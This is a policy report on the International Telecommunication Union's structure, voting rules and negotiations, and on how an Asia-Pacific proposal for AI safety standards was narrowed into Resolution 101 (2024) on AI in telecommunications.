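# The International Telecommunication Union as a venue for AI safety norms

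## What is the ITU, and why does it work on AI?

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), based in Geneva, is the United Nations agency for telecommunications and digital technology. It coordinates how countries share radio frequencies and satellite orbits, writes technical standards for communication networks, and helps developing countries build and run those networks. It has 194 member governments, called Member States, and the ITU (2026) counts more than 1,000 other members from industry and academia. Many of these are Sector Members, which are companies and other organisations that pay to take part in technical work but cannot vote. The ITU has also worked on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2017, and a growing number of its standards concern AI.

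### From the telegraph to the United Nations

In the middle of the nineteenth century telegraph wires already joined the main towns of many countries, but messages stopped at the border, where staff had to convert them to the next country's system. Twenty states sent representatives to Paris to deal with this, and on 17 May 1865 they signed the International Telegraph Convention. The ITU's own history lists what they wanted from it: standard equipment, uniform operating instructions, and common rules for tariffs and accounts. A new International Telegraph Union supervised later changes to the agreement. (Anthony Rutkowski, in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, puts the start earlier, at a meeting of telegraph operators in Vienna in 1850.)

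Radio raised the same problem. In 1902 Prince Henry of Prussia tried to send a courtesy message to President Theodore Roosevelt from a ship crossing the Atlantic, and the American shore station refused it because the ship's equipment was of a different type and nationality. Germany called a preparatory conference the next year, and in Berlin in 1906 delegates of 29 nations agreed on the first international radio regulations and made SOS the distress call at sea. A few months after the Titanic sank in 1912, delegates in London agreed on a common wavelength for distress signals and required every ship to keep radio silence at regular intervals so that operators could listen for them.

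The ITU's present name was chosen at a conference in Madrid in 1932. According to the ITU, an agreement with the United Nations, in force since 1 January 1949, recognised it as the specialised agency for telecommunications. Its aid to developing countries grew from the 1950s onwards, and in 1989 its highest conference recognised that this work should have the same status as standards and spectrum management.

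This history applies only partly to AI. Most of the early agreements solved compatibility problems, so each party had its own reasons to follow the common rule. A telegraph office that ignored it cut itself off from its neighbours, whereas a company that ignores an AI safety standard isn't cut off from anything. The distress rules of 1912 are a closer parallel because they required ships to stop transmitting for the benefit of strangers, but governments adopted them only after a disaster.

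### Who decides what

The ITU has three sectors, each with its own conferences, study groups and elected director. The Radiocommunication Sector manages radio frequencies and satellite orbits. The Telecommunication Standardization Sector (ITU-T) writes most of the ITU's AI standards. The Telecommunication Development Sector runs assistance projects and advises governments. In ITU usage, "developing countries" includes least developed countries, small island and landlocked developing states, and economies in transition.

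The ITU Constitution, together with ITU-T's rules of procedure, divides the main decisions as follows.

| Body | Who meets, and when | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Plenipotentiary Conference | All Member States, every four years | General policy, the strategic plan and spending limits; changes to the Constitution; elections of the Secretary-General, the sector directors and the Council |
| Council | 48 elected Member States, between Plenipotentiary Conferences | Oversight of money, plans and coordination on the conference's behalf |
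| World radiocommunication conference | Every three to four years | Changes to the treaty on radio frequencies and orbits |
| World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly (WTSA) | Every four years | ITU-T's working methods, which study groups exist and what they study |
| World Telecommunication Development Conference | Once between two Plenipotentiary Conferences | Priorities and programmes for development work |
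| Study groups | Standing groups of experts from Member States and Sector Members | Draft standards in one technical area |

The latest Plenipotentiary Conference met in Doha in November 2026. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 179 Member States and more than 3,000 delegates took part over three weeks. Each Member State has one vote there, as it does in the assemblies and study groups. The development conference last met in Baku in November 2025, where governments agreed on an action plan for bringing connectivity to everyone (ITU, 2025).

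Study groups draft the standards, but the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly (WTSA) decides what they work on. It creates and closes the groups and assigns each a set of Questions. The ITU's *Proceedings of the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly* (2022) defines a Question as a description of an area of work to study, normally leading to one or more standards. A government or company that wants a standard on an AI hazard therefore needs a study group whose mandate covers the hazard and a Question broad enough to include it. WTSA can also approve, change or reject draft standards that a study group sends to it.

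### Treaties, resolutions and Recommendations

A text from an ITU body may bind governments, guide the ITU's staff and study groups, or only offer a technical method for voluntary use.

The Radio Regulations are a treaty governing the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits. The ITU convenes the world radiocommunication conferences to revise them. They bind all Member States under the ITU Constitution. Governments must also take steps to make the operators they authorise comply, where those operators provide international services or could interfere with another country's radio services. This obligation exists because two transmitters on the same frequency can disrupt each other's signals across a border.

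A resolution directs the organisation itself. ITU-T's rules define a WTSA resolution as a text on the sector's organisation, working methods, programmes and topics of study. The Plenipotentiary Conference adopts resolutions for the ITU as a whole, including Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022) on AI and telecommunications. That resolution guides the ITU's AI programme, and the Secretary-General reports on it to the Council. A resolution can invite governments or companies to act, but it does not legally oblige them to.

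The ITU calls its technical standards Recommendations. It formally defines a Recommendation as "an answer to a Question or part of a Question", which may describe a preferred method for a task or recommend a procedure. One example is JPEG AI, a system that uses machine learning to compress images, which ITU-T produced jointly with two other standards bodies, ISO and IEC. Manufacturers can choose whether to build it into their cameras. The ITU has more than 6,000 Recommendations in force, most of them free to read, and they are voluntary until a country writes them into its law. The ITU says compliance is still high, and credits the Recommendations' international reach and quality. But this is its judgement of its own standards, and it concerns networks, where incompatible equipment is of little use, so it may not hold for AI.

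These 2022 definitions are still current. The 2024 edition of ITU's *WTSA Resolutions, Opinions and Actions*, which followed the assembly in New Delhi, includes the same rules of procedure. The Constitution and the treaty on international telecommunications prevail over any WTSA resolution that conflicts with them.

### How AI entered the work

The purposes listed in Article 1 of the ITU's Constitution concern telecommunications and do not mention AI. One reason the ITU works on AI is that operators now use it to run their networks. Another, older and less direct, is that the Constitution charges the ITU with spreading the benefits of new telecommunication technologies to all the world's inhabitants, which can easily be extended to promoting useful AI.

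The second reason shaped the ITU's early work on AI. The ITU dates that work from 2017 and says its aim is to find practical applications of AI to global problems. Its main platform for this is AI for Good, which it leads with more than 50 UN partners. AI for Good holds a yearly summit and also runs a start-up contest, a youth robotics competition, almost daily webinars and an online matching service with over 55,000 members. The 2025 summit, together with a UN event on the information society, drew over 11,000 participants from 169 countries. A year later, the summit and its partner forum drew over 12,000 people from 177 countries, according to ITU's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026). Attendance on this scale shows that governments and companies want to take part, but it doesn't show that they agree on rules, since a summit of this kind adopts no standards.

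By 2025 the ITU had so many AI projects that Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin began a review of them across all three sectors. Staff scored each activity on criteria such as strategic priority, risk, funding and scope for expansion, then judged whether to expand it, keep it or end it. The ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), dated 30 March, gave the Council the results. The secretariat inventoried over 100 AI activities and sorted them under three pillars.

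"Solutions and knowledge" covers AI for Good, early-warning tools for disasters, and a directory of AI projects across the UN system. The directory grew from 406 entries in 2024 to 729 in 2025. "Skills and capacity" is mostly training, such as a course on AI governance that opened in Geneva with participants from 33 countries and has since run in Asia-Pacific, Africa and the Americas. The ITU counts over 470 AI standards and related publications, published or in development, under "standards and policy".

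That last figure, over 470, counts both finished and unfinished texts and includes documents other than standards. In November 2025 the ITU (2025) gave the same figure for "AI standards" alone, so the broader label of March 2026 is probably more accurate. The total measures activity and does not show how many of the texts deal with harm.

The secretariat also asked the Council for more money, arguing that resources had to keep pace with AI for Good, the standards work and a new UN dialogue on AI governance that the ITU helps run. The Council noted the report at its session in April and May 2026. It also allocated more than 11 million Swiss francs of savings from the previous year to a long list of items, including short-term staff for AI for Good, satellite filings and computer systems. AI is a prominent part of the ITU's work, but it competes for funds with the Union's older business.

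### What "safety" means at the ITU

An AI safety norm is a shared expectation, in a standard, resolution or treaty, about how people should build, test or use AI to prevent harm. The ITU has worked on other safety norms since the days of SOS distress signals, and its Constitution still requires it to promote measures for "the safety of life". In its AI work, however, "safety", "trust" and "security" can refer to quite different problems.

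Much of the AI work in the ITU's study groups concerns the reliability of AI inside networks. Operators use machine learning to balance traffic, predict call quality and spot faults, and a bad model can degrade the service or bring it down. Study Group 12 works on how to assess quality with machine learning, Study Group 13 works on AI in future networks, and Study Group 11 has a new standard on methods and metrics for monitoring AI. The ITU specializes in telecommunications networks, and the experts needed for this work already attend its meetings.

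The ITU also works on the security and authenticity of AI systems and their output, with the aim of preventing fraud, intrusion and deception. Study Group 17 is drafting standards on threats to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, and on how these agents prove their identity. A joint effort with ISO, IEC and others has published two papers on standards for detecting deepfakes, which are fabricated images, sound or video that pass for real.

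Frontier risk is the risk of severe, large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, such as help with weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control. Work on this risk involves finding out what a model can do and what its developer has done to contain it. The March 2026 report lists no standard on either. The closest item is a study that an academic advisory body is still preparing. Its subjects include artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can), sustainability and new forms of computing.

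Security and frontier risk overlap somewhat. A standard for identifying AI agents might help investigators trace an agent that took part in a major cyberattack, but it would not show beforehand whether the underlying model was capable of one. In July 2026 the ITU presented its summit as a step towards "safe and responsible" AI, a phrase that can cover much useful work that does not address frontier risk.

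Every government has one vote in the ITU, and fee-paying companies help draft its standards. How does this structure shape the AI safety norms that come out of the ITU? Do those norms cover frontier risk, or only the reliability of networks and the security and authenticity of AI systems?

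## How does one country, one vote work in practice?

Tuvalu and China each have one vote at the ITU, regardless of population, market size or financial contribution. Under the ITU Constitution, the same rule applies when governments decide by correspondence.

Companies and other organisations attend the Plenipotentiary Conference only as observers. These include Sector Members such as the Internet Society, a non-profit that campaigns for an open internet. Its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) says that Sector Members generally don't chair meetings and have few chances to speak in the main ones, but they can join ad hoc meetings and talk to delegations about the topics under discussion.

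On paper, a majority of governments could decide almost anything the ITU does, but they seldom vote on matters of substance. When they voted on a treaty in 2012, more than a third of the delegations refused to sign it.

### Votes and majorities

A Member State can lose its vote in two ways. It can't vote while its arrears equal or exceed the contributions due for the previous two years. It also loses its vote if it fails to ratify the Constitution and its companion treaty, the Convention, within two years of their entry into force. Under these rules, 17 of the then 193 Member States had no vote before the 2012 conference, according to ITU's *What’s the difference between types of texts?*, a guide for that meeting. A state that has a vote but can't attend may ask another to cast a proxy vote for it.

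ITU's *General Rules of Conferences, Assemblies and Meetings of the Union* contain most of the voting procedure. A plenary decision is valid only if more than half of the accredited delegations with the right to vote are present or represented. A proposal passes if more delegations vote for it than against it, and a tie defeats it. Abstentions don't count towards the majority. But if they exceed half of all votes cast, the meeting must postpone the matter to a later session, where it can decide regardless of how many abstain.

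Delegations normally vote by raising their hands. Two can ask for a roll call and five can ask for a secret ballot, though according to the ITU's 2012 guide, no roll-call vote had ever taken place.

If all 179 delegations at the Doha conference of November 2026 had the right to vote and used it, the thresholds would be as follows.

| Decision | Rule | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | More than half of those voting for or against | 90 |
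| Election of the Secretary-General, the deputy or a sector director | More than half of those voting | 90 |
| Election to the Council | Most votes among the candidates from each region | No fixed number |
| Change to the Convention or the General Rules | More than half of accredited delegations with the right to vote | 90 |
| Change to the Constitution | Two thirds of accredited delegations with the right to vote | 120 |
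| Admission of a state outside the United Nations | Two thirds of all 194 Member States | 130 |

A change to the Convention needs 90 votes however many delegations are absent or abstain, but a resolution needs 90 only if every delegation votes. If 59 delegations abstain on a resolution, 120 votes remain and 61 are enough. In an extreme case, only 90 delegations attend (the minimum for a quorum), 45 of them abstain, and 23 votes pass the resolution. On a change to the Constitution, being absent or abstaining has the same effect as voting no, so any 60 delegations can block it by not voting.

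Governments routinely decide by ballot only in elections. Doreen Bogdan-Martin won a second term as Secretary-General at Doha with 164 of the 173 votes cast, according to Pham's *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*. Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed* reports that she was the only candidate. In a contested race, delegations hold up to three secret ballots and then a run-off between the two leading candidates.

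### Six regional groups

Most governments prepare for ITU conferences in regional groups. The Internet Society's *WTDC-25 key Proposals on Internet issues* (2025) lists the organisations through which they submit joint texts. The table gives the approximate number of Member States in each group.

| Group | Organisation | Member States |
|---|---|---|
| African | African Telecommunications Union (ATU) | 54 |
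| Arab | Council of Arab Ministers of Telecommunication and Information | 21 |
| Asia-Pacific | Asia-Pacific Telecommunity (APT) | 38 |
| European | European Conference of Postal and Telecommunications Administrations (CEPT) | 46 |
| American | Inter-American Telecommunications Commission (CITEL) | 35 |
| Russia-centred | Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC) | About 10 |

The African figure includes every country on the continent, and ten of them also belong to the Arab group. No group comes close to 90 votes alone. The African and Asia-Pacific groups together have 92, which is a majority only if nearly all their members attend and vote the same way. Africa and the Arab states have about 65 once the overlap is removed. They can block a change to the Constitution, but they can't pass a resolution against united opposition. Europe and the Americas, with 81, are in the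 same position.

Developing countries have a clear numerical majority across the groups, but they would have to vote together to use it, and even members of the same group don't agree on everything. This shows in how they prepare common proposals, which are texts that governments of one region submit jointly. The Asia-Pacific Telecommunity (2024) has described how it produced 45 of them for the standardization assembly in New Delhi. Its members negotiated over five preparatory meetings and settled the final texts in Adelaide and Bangkok. Each government then decided which proposals to endorse.

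None of the 45 proposals had the endorsement of more than 23 of the 38 governments. A proposed resolution on AI safety had 20 endorsements. A South Korean expert led the drafting, with help from China, India, Malaysia and Iran, but the record shows no endorsement from South Korea, Japan or Australia. A blank in the record may mean only that a government didn't reply in time. Still, a common proposal is evidence of broad regional support, not unanimity.

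The African group's first filing for Doha also came with a partial list of supporters. In the African Telecommunications Union's *Proposals for the Work of the Conference* (2026), dated 9 March, 21 governments endorsed two proposals, one for no change to the Constitution and one for no change to the Convention. In August, the Internet Society expected no amendments to either treaty. So the largest regional group went to Doha with no plan to use the two-thirds rule.

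Common proposals matter mainly because they reduce the number of texts a conference has to consider. Any Member State can submit a proposal, and a conference may discuss it once one other delegation supports it, but Internet Society staff note that most contributions arrive through the regional organisations. Reconciling six regional texts is far easier than reconciling the wishes of 194 governments, so a country that wants something included has a strong reason to persuade its neighbours first.

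### Why delegates seldom vote

Delegates reach almost all decisions by consensus, which the ITU guide calls "the tradition and practice". The drafting process makes this possible. Delegates put square brackets around words they still dispute and carry on with the rest. Once a text is stable, it goes to the plenary as a "blue document" for a first reading and returns as a "pink document" for the second. Any delegation can object at either reading. A chair who thinks agreement is near may "sound out the room", testing opinion informally so that nobody has to call a vote.

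The outcomes at Doha followed this pattern. Gibson reports that the 179 participating governments reached them by consensus. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 158 governments signed the Final Acts, the conference's formal record of its decisions. The other 21 didn't necessarily object, since a delegation may leave early or lack the authority to sign.

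Reservations make consensus easier in treaty negotiations. A reservation is a formal statement by which a government declines to be bound by part of a treaty, so a government that dislikes one article can let the text pass and exempt itself from that article. A government that disagrees with a resolution can put its objection on the record, but the ITU's staff must still carry the resolution out.

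Another reason is money. Under the ITU Constitution, each government chooses how many units to contribute. For 2024 to 2027, a unit is worth 318,000 Swiss francs a year. The United States and Japan have long contributed 30 units each, or about 9.5 million francs a year. A least developed country may choose a sixteenth of a unit, or about 20,000 francs. The largest contributors therefore pay some 480 times as much as the smallest for the same vote, and the ITU depends heavily on a few of these large contributors.

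This funding is only partly voluntary, because a government chooses its class but then owes the money in advance every year. A state that pays three units or more can reduce its class by at most 15 per cent at each Plenipotentiary Conference, with the result rounded down to a whole unit. A state at 30 units could therefore go to 25, and would then have to wait four years to go lower. Refusing to pay would be faster, and the ITU would lose income long before the government lost its vote. A 30-unit contributor would keep its vote until it owed about 19 million francs, and even then it would lose only one vote out of 194.

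It is hard to establish how often this threat changes a text, because a government need not make the threat explicitly. But it gives a majority a reason to hesitate before outvoting a large contributor on a programme that needs funding.

### Dubai, 2012: a majority wins the vote

The International Telecommunication Regulations are a treaty on the services that carry calls and data between countries. Governments agreed to it in 1988, when state-owned telephone companies still dominated the business. In December 2012 they met in Dubai, at the World Conference on International Telecommunications, to update the treaty.

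The main dispute was over the internet. Russia, China and many Arab and African governments wanted the treaty to recognise a larger role for states, and they supported new articles on network security and unsolicited bulk messages. The United States and most European countries feared these articles would give governments a pretext to control content, and preferred to leave the internet to the technical bodies and companies that already ran it.

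The consensus method came under strain before any formal vote. Late one night the chair gauged delegates' support for a resolution on the ITU's role in the growth of the internet. Delegates held up their placards, the chair declared that the majority was in favour, and the resolution was adopted. When a delegation asked whether this had been a vote, the chair said no.

The formal vote came the next day, on an African proposal to add a sentence to the treaty's preamble recognising that states have a right of access to international telecommunication services. *ITUの会議規則* ("The ITU's conference rules"), an article by a standards manager at the Japanese operator KDDI (Tsugawa 津川, 2014), reports that European countries and Canada opposed the addition. Iran then raised a point of order without warning and demanded a vote.

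Delegations first passed Iran's motion to end the debate by 93 to 0, with 16 abstentions. Under the General Rules, once such a motion passes, the chair must put the disputed point to a vote at once, so the opponents had no more time to bargain. Delegations then passed the African proposal by 77 to 33, with 8 abstentions. It needed 56 votes, a majority of the 110 cast for or against.

The chair then declared the whole revised treaty adopted. Tsugawa points out that delegates were supposed to vote only on whether to add one sentence to the preamble. He advises future delegates to learn the rules of procedure, because a good proposal can lose to opponents who know the rules better.

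A 70 per cent majority could not make any country sign the text. Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign in Dubai, 89 did and 55 did not. The signatories included Russia, China, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and South Africa. The United States, Canada, Australia, Japan, India, Kenya and all the members of the European Union did not sign. Some of these governments rejected the text outright, while others said they had to consult at home first.

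Holding back was so effective because of the Constitution's rules on consent. The Constitution lists the International Telecommunication Regulations among the texts that bind all Member States, but a revision enters into force only for states that have consented to it. A state that signs a revision applies it provisionally unless it objects when signing, and if it then says nothing for 36 months, the ITU treats it as having consented. This automatic consent does not apply to a state that never signs.

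The revised treaty came into force on 1 January 2015 for the governments that had accepted it. The 1988 version still applied to the other countries and to their dealings with those that had accepted the revision, even though the treaty was meant to supply common rules. Telecommunications traffic kept flowing because operators rely mostly on commercial contracts.

### The dispute returns in Doha

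Governments have argued ever since about whether to try again. Resolution 146 of the Plenipotentiary Conference provides for periodic review of the treaty, and the ITU has convened several expert groups under it. One of these groups, open to all Member States and Sector Members, reconvened in 2023. It held its sixth and last meeting on 19 January, according to ITU's *Report of the Sixth Meeting of the Expert Group* (2026), and its *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026) went to the Council in March.

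The papers for that meeting came from familiar groups. The ITU document register lists one from the United States, one from the RCC and a partner organisation, and a joint comment from eight European states, including Germany and the United Kingdom. Belarus, Tajikistan and the Russian operators MegaFon and Rostelecom also contributed. According to the RCC account of the meeting, the final report gave governments several options: suspend the discussion until a consensus emerged, reconvene the group, or call a new world conference to revise, streamline or even annul the treaty.

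After nearly three years, the group had agreed on a list of options but not on which to choose, so the decision passed to the Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha. A government that wants a new world conference on the treaty must propose it to the Plenipotentiary Conference, and the ITU General Rules set no special majority for the decision. In principle, 90 votes could have been enough to call one.

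On 7 November, two days before the conference opened, a group of African countries filed an amendment to Resolution 146. CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* stresses that this was a proposal to change the review process and did not itself alter how anyone runs the internet. Other governments had submitted proposals, some to reopen negotiations and some to end the review permanently. The Internet Society opposed a new conference, warning that it could revive the split of 2012 and lead to treaty rules on matters that technical bodies handle better.

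The ITU has not yet made public how the conference settled the matter. Its closing announcement gives no details, and CircleID found that only authorised ITU users can open the provisional Final Acts. The claim that Doha reached its outcomes by consensus suggests that nobody forced through a new conference against determined opposition, but it is equally consistent with a decision to study the matter further.

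### Who benefits from equal votes?

One view is that equal votes put the majority in charge. This is largely true of elections. A candidate for Secretary-General needs votes from governments of every size, and a secret ballot makes it hard for a large state to punish those who let it down. It is also true, up to a point, of resolutions. If 90 governments at a full conference wanted the ITU to study the risks of the most capable AI models, no government could legally stop them, since the instruction would go to the ITU's own staff and study groups. (The study groups approve technical standards by separate procedures, in which companies take part.)

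Dubai is weaker evidence than it first appears for the opposing view that consensus gives every large state something close to a veto. The United States and the European Union opposed the text and lost. Their protection was the right not to sign, which every Member State has, and Kenya's refusal had the same legal effect as America's. The practical effect was different because a telecommunications treaty can do without one small market much more easily than without the United States, Japan and the entire European Union.

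A near-veto over change is also more useful to governments that prefer the status quo. Opponents of a new telecommunications treaty have only had to withhold their agreement, because the 1988 rules stay in force for them. Russia is a large state too, but consensus had not helped it get a new conference, which the group it leads was still requesting as of January 2026.

Under one country, one vote, a majority can start work on AI safety but has little power to make the result apply in the few countries whose companies build the most capable models. The United States and China are well ahead of the rest, so a treaty on how to test those models could attract 150 signatures and still fail to cover most of the developers if those two governments stayed out. By contrast, every country that signs a telecommunications treaty has networks to which the rules apply.

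Large states probably exert their influence during drafting, before any vote. If a major power objects to a clause in a regional meeting or a drafting group, the simplest way to keep the rest of the text is to weaken the clause or drop it. Vote counts don't show this, because the original clause never reaches a vote. To see what was lost, one has to compare the first draft with the final text.

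## How did a proposal on AI safety become a resolution on AI in telecommunications?

The ITU has published proposals that governments filed for its first two resolutions on AI, so anyone can compare them with the adopted texts. They differ most in the case of the October 2024 standardization assembly in New Delhi. Asia-Pacific governments asked that assembly for technical standards on "AI safety and trustworthiness", but it adopted a resolution on the use of AI in telecommunications that does not contain the word "safety". Much of this narrowing had already happened two years earlier in Bucharest, where the Plenipotentiary Conference agreed on the ITU's first AI resolution.

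### Bucharest, 2022

Governments had discussed an AI resolution since at least 2018. They failed to agree on one at a standardization assembly and again at the 2022 development conference, according to the Internet Society's *OMAC Roundtable #10 Meeting Summary* (2022). When the Plenipotentiary Conference opened that September, delegates had three proposals to work from.

The African group's proposal was the most ambitious. According to the Internet Society's guide to the proposals, *ITU Plenipotentiary 2022* (2022), it called for the ITU to give priority to AI, write a toolkit to help governments build up an AI sector, and study the economic and social effects of AI, especially in developing countries. It also called for the Secretary-General to set up mechanisms to mitigate the risks of AI. But it described national AI regulation as a sovereign right, so its sponsors were apparently asking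 for help with AI rather than for international rules.

Europe and North America wanted much less. In CEPT's *Draft New Resolution [EUR-2]* (2022), European governments wrote that many of the social, economic and ethical issues around AI fell outside the ITU's mandate, and wanted the Secretary-General to keep the ITU's AI activities within it. Canada and the United States' *Draft New Resolution [CAN/USA-1]* (2022) set almost the same condition. It would have directed the ITU's AI work towards building networks on which AI can run and using AI to make networks more efficient.

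Delegates merged the proposals into one working text, listed in the ITU's register as *Consolidated proposals for new Resolution on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), and were still revising it in the second week. *The ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference 2022* (2022), an account of that week by the consultancy Access Partnership, describes worries that the ITU would exceed its mandate. Work on the economic and social impact of AI was contentious because other international organisations already did it. Some governments, which the account does not name, wanted the ITU to play a larger part.

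ITU's *Resolution 214* (2022) is much closer to the North American draft than to the African one. It has the North American title and nearly the same wording in its main instruction to the Secretary-General, which covers the two network tasks. It omits the African requests for risk mechanisms and impact studies. The words "risk", "safety", "security" and "trust" do not appear in the resolution, and the closest phrase is "opportunities and challenges".

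African governments got some of what they wanted. The resolution supports AI for Good and an online repository of AI projects, and provides for training and advice, particularly for developing countries. The Internet Society credits this focus on capacity building with making agreement possible after the earlier failures. The Secretary-General must also report on the ITU's AI activities every year. Global Partners Digital's *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary* calls the resolution the ITU's first AI-specific one, so it gave the whole organisation a formal basis for work under way since 2017.

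Under the resolution, whatever the ITU does must be "within its mandate and core competencies", and it may continue work on "AI related to telecommunications/ICTs" (information and communication technologies). The ITU's Constitution doesn't mention AI, so any government can object that an AI project falls outside the mandate. The condition about telecommunications excludes AI that has no link to networks. Software that predicts cable faults clearly meets that condition, but a test of whether a chatbot would help someone make a pathogen doesn't, at least on a narrow reading.

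The resolution can also be read broadly, because it doesn't define ICTs and a large AI model is arguably an ICT itself. *The World Standardization Assembly. The future of innovation*, by the Spanish operator Telefónica, describes a lasting division over what the ITU may standardise. It says Western governments accept ITU standards on a new technology only for its use in telecommunications networks, while the rest of the world thinks the ITU may standardise every aspect of ICTs. Both sides could therefore accept the Bucharest wording and still disagree about what it permitted.

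Resolution 214 was in force when governments met in New Delhi two years later, and all three drafts on AI there cited it.

### Three drafts for New Delhi

The Asia-Pacific Telecommunity's *Draft New Resolution [APT-AI]* (2024) is dated 22 September, about three weeks before the assembly. Its sponsors noted that the ITU already had more than 220 AI standards published or in preparation, and argued that it now needed to focus on safety and trustworthiness. A South Korean expert had led the drafting, but the Telecommunity's page for the proposal, *New Res (AI)*, lists a contact at China Telecom as the lead.

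The draft had four instructions for the ITU's study groups:

1. Develop standards on AI safety and trustworthiness, along with definitions, guidelines, assessment procedures and tools.
2. Take safety and trustworthiness into account in other standards, such as those on network management, energy use and smart cities.
3. Promote studies on assessing AI risks, resisting adversarial attacks and reducing bias, with attention to differences of language and culture.
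4. Review existing AI standards from time to time to keep them safe and trustworthy as the technology changes.

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make an AI system fail by feeding it misleading input. For instance, an intruder might disguise malicious traffic so that a network's detection software classifies it as normal. A standard could specify how to test the software against such attacks before an operator relies on it.

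All this was limited to telecommunications. The draft defined AI safety as ensuring that systems "operate without posing intolerable or unacceptable risks in telecommunication/ICT environments", and trustworthiness as users' ability to rely on them to perform accurately. Its preamble mentioned the misuse of AI, but in terms of damage to networks and to development goals that depend on them. It also warned of unfair or discriminatory treatment of customers. Although this was the most safety-minded of the three drafts, it contained nothing about frontier risk, with no mention of weapons, loss of human control or the most capable general-purpose models.

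Three days earlier, the post-Soviet group had filed its own text, the Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications' *Draft New Resolution [RCC-AI]* (2024). It covered more subjects, including energy, transport, health care, education and employment, and its preamble declared that AI should benefit all of humanity. But it gave the study groups no instructions. Its operative clauses concerned partnerships, seminars and training, and it asked the ITU Council to create a working group on AI. In June, the Council had already received a more modest proposal, ITU's *Proposed draft new Resolution* (2024), for an ad hoc AI group inside an existing working group.

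Australia, Canada and the United States' *Draft New Resolution [AUS/CAN/USA-AI]* (2024) is dated 23 September, one day after the Asia-Pacific text. The draft called for the study groups to "continue work on applying AI to telecommunications/ICTs" and to keep their AI standards up to date, both "within their mandates and core competencies". It did not mention risk assessment, attacks or bias.

Several clauses in the joint draft match the Asia-Pacific draft almost exactly, but without the safety language. For example, both preambles recognise that AI makes new telecommunications applications and services possible, and only the Asia-Pacific draft adds "but at the same time, address the associated potential risks and safety concerns".

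The three governments may have edited the Asia-Pacific text, or both groups may have worked from a common source. The first seems more likely because Australia belongs to the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity and would have seen the regional text before it was submitted. Australia didn't endorse that text on the record and co-sponsored the rival one.

### What the assembly kept

The assembly opened on 15 October, and by 20 October the working text, ITU's *Draft New Resolution [AI]* (2024), had the title of the joint draft. The final version is ITU's *Resolution 101* (2024), which the table compares with the two drafts that contained instructions for study groups.

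| Subject | Asia-Pacific draft | Australia, Canada and the United States | Resolution 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | AI safety and trustworthiness in telecommunications | AI in support of telecommunications | AI in support of telecommunications |
| Main task | Write standards on AI safety and trustworthiness | Continue applying AI to telecommunications | Continue applying AI to telecommunications |
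| Risk assessment, adversarial attacks, bias | Promote studies | Nothing | Nothing |
| Review of AI standards | To ensure safety and trustworthiness | In view of new opportunities and challenges | In view of new opportunities and challenges |
| Technical guidance for developing countries | On safety and trustworthiness standards | On international AI standards in telecommunications | On international AI standards in telecommunications |
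| Progress report to the next assembly | Yes | No | No |

The word "safe" appears once in Resolution 101, in the name of a UN General Assembly resolution that the preamble cites. "Trustworthiness" appears twice, both in the preamble. One of those clauses shows how the compromise worked. The Asia-Pacific governments' text referred to dialogue among governments, companies and others on the challenges of AI safety and trustworthiness. The joint draft referred to dialogue on the "opportunities and potential challenges" of AI in telecommunications. The assembly took the list of participants from the Asia-Pacific text and the subject from the joint draft, then added "including aspects of trustworthiness" at the end.

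The other clause says that robust standards should improve the "efficiency, capabilities and trustworthiness" of telecommunications that use AI. Here trustworthiness is one quality of a good network.

The operative clauses of Resolution 101 kept some wording from the Asia-Pacific draft but changed what it applied to. The sponsors had asked for assessment procedures and tools on AI safety. Under the resolution, study groups may write assessment procedures for applying AI to telecommunications, and the tools are for making AI-enabled networks more efficient and capable. The resolution also lists energy use and the Internet of Things, which were in the Asia-Pacific draft but not in the joint one.

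The post-Soviet group contributed the description of AI as a "key enabler" for telecommunications and a clause on cooperation with ISO and IEC. It didn't get a new Council working group on AI. Instead, the resolution invites members to monitor the ITU's AI activities through the existing working group, which handles the UN's information-society and development goals.

The practical loss is smaller than the change of title suggests, at least for AI inside networks. Resolution 101 names reliability and security among the subjects for study groups, so an expert who wants a standard on adversarial attacks can propose it as security work. The Asia-Pacific sponsors lost an instruction to do that work and a report in four years' time on whether anyone had done it. Work on bias is harder to fit under the resolution's remaining headings.

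The preamble also has some value. The Internet Society's *ITU World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly 2024 (WTSA-24)* (2024) explains that delegates can cite preamble clauses at later meetings to justify new work and treat them as wording on which governments have agreed. In a separate decision linked to cybersecurity, the assembly told study groups to coordinate their discussions of "trust" and "trustworthiness" and to report to ITU-T's advisory group. That decision is not specific to AI, but it gives supporters of the lost clauses another place to raise them.

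Other Asia-Pacific proposals fared worse. The Internet Society records that the assembly rejected draft resolutions on digital identity and on post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. For each topic, the assembly instead issued a short note encouraging a study group to continue existing work. The AI proposal might also have been rejected if its sponsors had insisted on their text.

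In a paper for a UN commission on science and technology, the ITU's secretariat has since presented Resolution 101 as further evidence of the ITU's recognised role in "trusted AI standards". This overstates the resolution, which mentions only the trustworthiness of AI in telecommunications.

### Baku, 2025

On 18 November 2025, the second day of the development conference in Baku, eight African governments and Kuwait submitted the *Draft New Resolution on AI for Development* (ITU, 2025). Egypt led the group, which also included South Africa, Tanzania and Tunisia. A week later the negotiators had a compromise text, the *New resolution on AI Technologies in Telecommunication Development* (ITU, 2025), which became Resolution 91.

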